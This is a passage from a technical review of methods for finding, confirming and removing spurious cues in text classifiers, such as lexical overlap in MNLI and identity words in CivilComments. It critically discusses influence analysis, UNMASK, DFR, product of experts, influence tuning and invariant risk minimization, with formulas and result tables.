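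The paper also argues that statistics about single features cannot reveal abstract patterns such as overlap. That is true of PMI and the z-statistic, but some other data-based methods can find such patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava recovered the overlap cue from MNLI's training data by having a language model propose patterns as executable rules. Attribution still has the advantage of examining the model itself.

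A random validation set is a poor place to find strong cues, because the more reliable a cue is in the data, the fewer mistakes it causes on data from the same source. Suppose a token occurs in 1% of tweets and 95% of those tweets are toxic. Of 2,000 validation tweets, 20 contain the token and only one of those is non-toxic. The toxicity classifier's 91.1% accuracy implies about 180 errors in total. If it mislabels that one tweet because of the token, the mistake would barely affect a count over all the errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach, and suggest that annotators could build difficult sets interactively.

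Another option is to search the classifier's weights, which requires no misclassified examples. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, train a linear classifier on top of a fixed text encoder $M$. They extract phrases from the training data, have a language model remove those related to the labels, and score each remaining phrase $c$ for label $k$:

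$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

With two labels, this is how strongly the classifier favours label $k$ when the phrase is the whole input. In notes on chest X-rays, the method linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the classifier's recall on healthy cases by 2.1% and lowered its recall on diseased cases by 2.2%. These effects are small, and a phrase may affect the classifier differently on its own than in a sentence. The results for online comments were also mixed, because the supposedly spurious words for offensive comments included "troll" and "hate".

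### When the test input lacks the cue

The absence of a cue can also cause an error, as probably happened when a model learned to treat a missing date as a sign of the other label. Feature attribution cannot highlight a missing cue. Bacha and George (2025) tested this with images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the corner of training images of sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in one such image. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and TFA highlighted the square in it.

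Their score is the gradient of the cosine between the two images' parameter gradients, taken with respect to the training image's pixels and averaged over noisy copies of it. They motivate it with a small linear model. The correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, but in every training point except one, $x_2 = 0$. The exception is $(0, c)$. Under least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the prediction for a test point $(0, t)$ is

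$$\frac{t c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

and all of it comes from the second feature of that one training point. If $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 3$, the prediction is 2.4. To get this result, the calculation multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The image method omits that multiplication. In the linear model, with the rest of the data fixed, the gradient alone would be the same for every training point, including those where the second feature is zero.

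Bacha and George also measured whether the highlighted pixels matter. For 50 test images, they took the 20 most influential images from a reserved set, kept only some of each image's pixels and trained the network for one step on the result. Keeping the 10% of pixels highlighted most strongly lowered the loss on the test image by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The advantage was largest at 20% of pixels and no longer statistically clear at 70%. They calculated their confidence intervals as if all 1,000 image pairs were independent, but each test image occurs in 20 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

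In a further experiment, the researchers varied how common the cue was by putting a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. They put the same square on test images of ships. As the share of dog images with the square rose, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the square. Part of the second increase may come from the ranking, because when more dog images have the square, more of the retrieved images will contain one to highlight.

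These results seem to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that influence rankings do not expose a cue when the input lacks it. But Adebayo and colleagues' statistical test used only the classes of the top-ranked images, while Bacha and George examined the contents of the images. In the sheep experiment, the square was also so closely tied to one label that its absence indicated the other label. A weaker cue might not cause such errors.

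### Token highlights in language models

Similar tools now exist for language models, mostly for tracing facts and style. The tokens they highlight can depend heavily on technical choices. In one task in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the Qwen model learned invented rules, such as sending a vehicle to a certain queue if it has stalled. The paper compared two loss functions using the same model, question and relevant training document. With cross-entropy, the highlights fell on the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the negative log-odds, they fell on the words that state the outcome, and the document ranked 12th.

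Choosing the best tokens mattered less on an existing set of factual questions. Deleting top-ranked documents lowered accuracy far more after the loss was switched to the log-odds. For one method, TRAK, the drop rose from 8% to 40%. With that loss, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. *dattri-LLM* also shows token scores for a 410-million-parameter model, but only as illustrations.

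Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation by starting from a text that the model has generated. They make two altered copies of the model, one trained for ten steps toward that text and one for ten steps away from it. The influence of a training text is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. A language model's loss is an average over tokens, so the same comparison can score individual tokens. The score cannot distinguish training texts that support the generated text from those that oppose it, because the absolute value discards the sign.

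The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia and on literary texts. They retrained the literary model without the passages their method ranked highest for four generated texts, and the loss on those texts rose more than it did with any of three other ranking methods. On Wikipedia, they measured the effect of one further training step on a single top-ranked passage, and a simple keyword search did better than their method. All these tests evaluate whole passages, so they do not show whether the method highlighted the right tokens.

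For reward models, the closest work still relies on people reading the training examples. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) ranks preference pairs by their contribution to a bias toward long answers. The four pairs that contributed most all favoured wordier responses, and three of them had flipped labels. A similar ranking for flattery turned up pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user's opinion. Each ranking used a validation set that targeted the bias, so the researchers had to suspect the cue before they could trace it.

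## Confirming that a classifier depends on a cue, and removing it

Confirming that a classifier relies on a cue requires changing the cue without changing the correct label, for example by masking "!" in tweets. A correlation between the cue and a label does not prove reliance, nor does a list of influential training examples.

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) presents statistical evidence, obtained without such an intervention, that models rely on lexical cues. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. The researchers took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. Among test examples containing such a word, they compared a model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with a different label. Their permutation test shuffles which predictions are correct, keeping the total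 fixed, and calculates how often the usual-label group would do at least as well by chance. For three RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI, this probability was at most $2.2 \times 10^{-23}$.

Chance therefore cannot explain the gap in accuracy, but something other than reliance on the cue might. The exceptions may be harder or, as Serrano and colleagues suggest, of lower quality. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison in their system UNMASK, but only to screen cues before a stricter test. All ten of their MNLI cues passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but several failed the stricter test.

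### Writing cues as executable tests

UNMASK searches for cues without influence scores. On MNLI, the search has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After merging near-duplicates, the program has reduced 625 candidates to 172.
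3. The program runs every pattern on 70% of the pairs and keeps those with a significant link to a label and an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then repeats the test on the remaining 30%.
4. It ranks the survivors by odds ratio, by how common they are and by how reliably they predict the label, and keeps ten.

The code shows what the program tested, which can be less than the description suggests. The pattern called "contradictory absolute terms" is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", whether or not those words contradict anything in the other sentence.

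### Editing a cue out of the text

To test whether the classifier relies on the cue, GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the code returns false but the correct label stays the same. The program runs the code to confirm that it returns false, and Qwen3-32B checks the label by labelling the new pair without seeing the intended answer. In one MNLI pair, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies it "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deletes "all" from the premise in two places and changes the hypothesis to say that temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown, so the pair is still a contradiction.

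For a cue linked to label $k$, the effect of an edit is the change in that label's probability:

$$\Delta p = p_k(x_{\text{edited}}) - p_k(x)$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

| Cue in MNLI | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
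|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
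| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "every" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
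| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model relies on the last cue, but their test was too small to settle this for BERT. BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two cues that passed. The cue failed because there were only 27 edited pairs and the effect varied widely among them. They calculate that a test this small would detect such an effect only 34% of the time. That figure appears to assume the usual 5% significance level, and at the 1% level they used, it would be closer to 15%. About 120 pairs would have given an 80% chance of detection.

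The contrast between the two models is better supported. For the three cues that only BERT was susceptible to, RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points in every training run.

The confirmed effects may look larger than they are because GPT-4o removes all the listed cues in a pair together. The edit to the Nepal pair, for example, removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each effect as an upper limit on what the single cue contributes. The nine confirmed cues also represent fewer than nine separate dependencies, since three of them are versions of lexical overlap.

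The edits may also change the correct label slightly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five had weakened the original relation, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should become less confident after such an edit. If its confidence fell by 70 points in a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by 7 points, about as much as it did for the weakest confirmed cues. The effects for overlap are harder to explain this way. Edits of the same size that left the cue in place would have been a useful control.

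### Why sentiment words failed the test

UNMASK did not confirm that sentiment classifiers depend on any of the cues it found. It found ten strong patterns in SST-2 and ten in IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". It had enough examples to test five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns on BERT. Removing the words lowered the probability of the label linked to them by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

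Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, whereas overlap has no logical connection to entailment. This is a good reason not to call the words spurious, but it doesn't explain why the predictions hardly changed, because a classifier that uses "terrible" for a good reason is still using it. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that models have learned to ignore these words, which is hard to believe of a sentiment classifier with 92% accuracy.

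Redundancy is a more likely explanation. The edited review must still be negative, so other words have to express the opinion, and the average IMDB review, at 231 tokens, has room for them. Suppose a review has a score of 6 for "negative" and "terrible" contributes one point. Losing that point lowers the probability from 99.8% to 99.3%. In an NLI pair with a score of 1, losing one point lowers the probability from 73% to 50%. The size of $\Delta p$ therefore depends on how confident the classifier already was. Measuring the change in the score instead would remove this problem.

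Results from CivilComments also contradict the paper's explanation. Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" are as directly relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to sentiment, so by the same reasoning they should have failed the test. Yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any cue. The test measures whether a pattern affects predictions but cannot show whether the pattern is spurious, and researchers disagree about that even for ordinary words.

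The other CivilComments results are more worrying. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. All ten cues had a significant effect on both models when the edits removed them together. When the edits removed one cue at a time, exclamations such as interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

### What UNMASK and influence analysis can each find

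The first half of UNMASK needs only labelled data, so Ravuru and Srivastava also ran it on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic, answers of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for being rejected. In the mathematics subset, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being chosen. They did not test a reward model, so these results don't show whether reward models rely on these cues.

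Some of the patterns may also be legitimate. The safety pattern with an odds ratio of 161 combines a request for personal information with a refusal, and refusing such a request is often right. Names of Harry Potter houses marked the chosen answers in another subset, and Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise in one topic.

UNMASK can find relations between two sentences, such as overlap or a difference in length, but only if GPT-4o identifies them and can write them as code. Ravuru and Srivastava say this requirement excludes topic and style.

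UNMASK can also miss rare tokens, because the prompt requires a pattern to recur within a batch. If a token occurs in 1% of texts, about 6% of batches should contain it in at least two of their 40 examples, which is roughly eight batches in the whole search. For a token in 0.1% of texts, the figure is fewer than one batch in a thousand, so UNMASK would probably miss a cue like "PeopleSoft". Most of its patterns also match whole words, so they would not isolate a fragment such as "##oft".

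Influence analysis with token scores can find both, because it works with the model's own tokens and starts from a particular prediction. Unlike UNMASK, it also identifies the training texts involved. The two approaches complement each other, since a developer could write a token found by influence analysis as an executable test and then edit the token out.

### Balancing the groups a cue creates

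Code that detects a cue can also sort the training data. For each confirmed cue, UNMASK divides the examples by label and whether they contain the cue, which gives six groups in MNLI and four in CivilComments. It then takes the same number of examples from each group, so the cue no longer predicts the label.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the model's output layer, using a sample balanced across groups. People normally have to label these groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation needs the same labels, and trains a model to minimise the loss on the group where the loss is highest.

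Product of experts uses the cues differently. A small classifier that sees only the cues gives each label $k$ a probability $b_k$. During training, the method combines this with the main model's probability $p_k$:

$$\hat{p}_k \propto p_k\, b_k$$

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the small cue-based classifier gives the correct label 0.9, the combined probability of that label is 0.9, so the error that drives the training step is only 0.1. If the small classifier gives the correct label 0.1, the error is 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the cues fail. Developers discard the small classifier after training.

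The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. For CivilComments, it is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each combining one of eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label.

| Training method | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| DFR, output layer only | No gain | 71.8 |
| DFR, whole model | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 |

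The best method raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by at most 1.2 points, but much of the reliance on overlap remained. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%, rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 19% for subsequences and from 5% to 35% for constituents. The lexical overlap accuracy also varied by about 19 points between training runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained only 4.1 points.

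DFR's results on MNLI show that a smaller reaction to edits does not prove that a repair worked. DFR reduced the average effect of the edits by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But it did not improve results on HANS, and it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on MNLI overall and from 62% to 38% on MNLI's worst group. The edits may have had less effect because the retrained layer was less confident in general, which would shrink every change in probability.

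On CivilComments, DFR slightly exceeded the 70.1% that an earlier study reported for groups labelled by hand, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The confirmation step probably contributed little to the gain. Using all ten cues, including the one that failed the stricter test, gave 70.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The choice of cues mattered more, but UNMASK's cues were not always better. With DFR, the ten words with the highest PMI, after the same statistical filter, gave 68.2%. With product of experts, the unfiltered PMI words gave 69.3% and UNMASK's cues gave 66.0%.

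### Balancing thousands of words

Serrano and colleagues tried to remove far more correlations at once. They gave every training example a weight $q_i$ and searched for weights that would make each of the $K$ labels equally common among the examples containing any given word $w$:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i\, \mathbf{1}[w \in x_i,\; y_i = y]}{\sum_i q_i\, \mathbf{1}[w \in x_i]} = \frac{1}{K}$$

SNLI has 3,866 words that occur often enough to include. No set of weights can satisfy all these equations, but the best set reduced the average departure from equal shares from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, the average departure fell from 15.4 to 4.7 points. MNLI was already nearly balanced, and the method made it less balanced.

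New RoBERTa models trained with these weights lost or gained about a point of validation accuracy. The evidence of reliance became weaker but remained very strong, with a probability of at most $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$ for SNLI. Small networks trained from scratch on the weighted data showed the same pattern, so pretraining was not the cause. These probabilities depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the gap, so they don't measure how much reliance was left.

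Serrano and colleagues suggest that the rarer combinations lack variety. The word "nobody" is an extreme example. To balance it, the 13 exceptions would need an average of 364 times the weight of each contradiction, and a model could memorise those 13 sentences without learning anything general from them.

Balancing single words also made pairs of words less balanced. In a sample of 200 word pairs from SNLI, the average departure from balance rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points, so a model could recover the old associations from combinations of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky had illustrated this problem with "very good" and "not bad".

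### Deleting or relabelling influential examples

A more selective repair is to use influence scores to find and delete the training examples that most support a wrong prediction. Deletion tests show that this can weaken a prediction, but removing a widespread cue means deleting many examples. To stop "nobody" from predicting contradiction in SNLI, a developer would have to delete all but six or seven of the 2,368 contradictions that contain it. The classifier would then have almost no examples from which to learn the word's meaning.

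Relabelling keeps the text. If $g_i'$ is the gradient of example $i$ with its new label, the influence function predicts that the loss against the current prediction will rise by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_t^\top H^{-1}(g_i - g_i')$$

Relabelling training examples makes sense when the labels are wrong, and might have helped with the inconsistently labelled stories about PeopleSoft. But most spurious cues occur in examples whose labels are correct, so relabelling them would teach the classifier something false. Replacing the cue in the training text, as Yeh and colleagues did with toxic comments, avoids this problem.

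The strongest reported gains from deletion come from a method that scores training examples by how hard they are to learn, rather than by their influence on a prediction. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless calls these measures "influence scores". One of them, EL2N, is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training, $\lVert p_i - y_i \rVert_2$. This difference is the part of TracIn's last-layer score that reflects how well the model fits the training text. EL2N leaves out the training text's similarity to the text being classified, which TracIn's score includes.

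The researchers trained BERT to detect sexism using 8,272 non-sexist and 1,269 sexist texts, and tested it on other datasets. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores, after the researchers deleted 30% of the training data.

| Deleted examples | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Random | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Hardest non-sexist | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Easiest non-sexist | 35.1 | 46.2 |
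| Hardest of both labels | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| Easiest sexist and hardest non-sexist | 58.2 | 61.4 |

These gains are large, but they may have little to do with cues. A classifier that labeled every text non-sexist would score about 34 on EXIST, so the original classifier was probably predicting that label far too often. Deleting the non-sexist texts that most resemble sexist ones makes the classifier more likely to predict "sexist", which would raise its score regardless of which words it relies on.

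Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also report that many of the hard examples with suspected cues are sexist texts that someone minimally edited to make them harmless. Training on such texts should discourage a classifier from relying on the wording, so deleting them could increase that reliance. Changing the suspected cues in the test texts would have shown whether reliance rose or fell.

### Influence tuning

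Han and Tsvetkov keep all the training data and change what the model learns from it. Their earlier comparison showed that training texts with the same label as a test text were more influential when they also shared its cue. Influence tuning trains the model to remove that difference. For a randomly chosen training text $t$, take $k$ texts with the same label and the same cue (group $A$) and $k$ texts with the same label but a different cue (group $B$). The extra loss is

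$$J = \left( \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in A} I(a,t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in B} I(b,t) \right)^2$$

where $I$ is the cosine between two texts' gradients. $J$ is zero when both groups are equally influential on average.

Training alternates between ordinary steps, which reduce the usual loss, and steps that reduce $J$. Because $J$ is computed from gradients, its gradient contains second derivatives. These appear only in products with the Hessian, and LiSSA also uses such products. Each round of influence tuning used 50 to 100 texts $t$, with three to five in each group.

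A faster version, embedding tuning, uses only the output-layer weights for the correct label $y$. The gradient for those weights is $(p_y - 1) f$, where $f$ is the text's vector. The factor $p_y - 1$ does not affect the cosine, so $I(a,t)$ becomes the cosine between the two texts' vectors. The method then trains BERT to give texts with the same label equally similar vectors whether or not they share the cue. This requires no second derivatives.

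Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions on two artificial tasks. In TextLen, which they also used in their earlier comparison, a token at the start of a text is correlated with its length in the training data but matches the label only half the time in the test data. In MSGS, a grammatical feature determines the label, and the order of certain words matches the label in 99.7% of training sentences and 66.7% of test sentences.

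They compared the results with adversarial training, which adds a second classifier trained to recover the cue from BERT's vectors. BERT is trained both to predict the label and to make the second classifier fail. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 83.4 |
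| Influence tuning | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the cue | 85.0 | – |

Both versions significantly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract also claims a significant advantage over adversarial training, but the reported tests compare each method only with ordinary fine-tuning. With five runs per method, a two-point lead on TextLen could be due to chance.

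On TextLen, each round of influence tuning brought the difference between the groups close to zero, and the ordinary steps that followed partly restored it. The difference ended at 0.035, compared with 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a model trained without the cue. The influence-tuned models probably still relied on the cue somewhat, which fits the accuracy gap between them and the model trained without it.

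Influence tuning requires knowing which cue each sampled text contains. When Han and Tsvetkov limited this information to 5% of the training data, influence tuning reached 78.2% on TextLen and 81.7% on MSGS, no better than adversarial training with full information. Some of these runs failed to fit even the training set, and the averages exclude them.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue is linked to the label more strongly in one than in the other. It then penalises the model for using anything whose reliability varies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the common version of the objective:

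$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ gives the model's scores, and $w$ is a number that multiplies them. If a different $w$ would improve the predictions in one environment, the derivative is not zero and a penalty is added to the training loss.

Suppose a token matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only this token and predicts with 80% confidence is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. Its score is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, so the two derivatives are $1.39 \times (0.8 - 0.7) = 0.139$ and $-0.139$. These cancel in ordinary training, but IRM penalises their squares, which add up. With $\lambda = 100$, the penalty is about 3.8. Ignoring the token would remove this penalty and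 raise the summed loss by only about 0.39, so it gives a lower IRM objective.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested three ways in which a cue can arise:

- Label-generated: the label determines a word such as "moon" or "sun", which they inserted before common words like "the" throughout the text.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection bias: they inserted nothing, but sampled texts so that an existing feature, such as length or star rating, went with the label.

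They trained only an output layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and reversed the cue in the test data. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the cue | Amazon: is a book review helpful? | AG News: topic | IMDB: thriller or romance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
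| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM helped in all nine cases, but the result for confounding is less secure than it looks in the table. In the paper's separate search for a good value of $\lambda$, ordinary training beat IRM in all twelve confounding settings, by 1 to 3 points even at the best value, although the text says that IRM always did better. The search also used accuracy on out-of-distribution data to choose $\lambda$, and a developer facing an unknown cue would not have that data.

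Grunenwald and colleagues identify three conditions under which IRM should fail. If the cue is equally strong in every environment, the penalty does not favor other features. If the hidden variable's effect on the label changes between environments, there may be no stable relationship to find. On some tasks, IRM should also fail when label proportions differ between environments. For example, a film's genre shapes the words of its description, so the best prediction from a given set of words depends on the proportion of thrillers in the environment. The last two conditions come from theory, and the experiments kept label proportions equal to avoid the third.

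A less artificial experiment used biographies in which gender was a cue for profession. The link was 99% in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed it. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8% to 47%, still below guessing. The researchers used gender labels to construct the environments, so they knew the cue even though the training objective did not use it. They cite earlier work that found limited benefits when MNLI's naturally occurring genres served as the environments.

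Cues that carry some meaning are harder to remove cleanly. In film reviews, the researchers linked the name Morgan Freeman to positive labels and Adam Sandler to negative ones. Under ordinary training, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points. IRM with $\lambda = 100$ cut this to 4.9 points, but part of the improvement came from averaging opposite effects. The misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews, while on positive reviews it raised accuracy by 5.1 points, apparently because the model had learned to react to the name in the opposite way.

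### What each method requires and costs

The gains in this table come from different tests, so they show whether each method worked on its own task, not which is best.

| Method | Needed in advance | Gain (points) | Cost on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR with UNMASK's cues | Code that detects each cue | 12.9 on CivilComments' worst group | 1.6 points of average accuracy |
| Product of experts with group weights | Code that detects each cue | 12.6 on HANS | At most 1.2 points on MNLI |
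| Balancing single words | A list of words | Weaker evidence of reliance | About a point either way |
| Deleting hard examples | Difficulty scores, but no cue | Up to 20.6 F1 on EXIST | Depends on which examples go |
| Influence tuning | The cue in a sample of texts | 4.5 on TextLen, 12.9 on MSGS | Not reported |
| IRM | Environments in which the cue's strength differs | 6.9 to 58.1 with the cue reversed | 2.2 to 11.7 points |

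IRM seems to lose the most accuracy partly because the ordinary data still contained the cue. A model that stops using a cue is meant to lose the correct answers the cue gave it. The film reviews are a fairer comparison because some test reviews had no inserted name. On those, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.6% at $\lambda = 100$, so the strong penalty also suppressed some useful information. With $\lambda = 10$, accuracy over all the test reviews rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.
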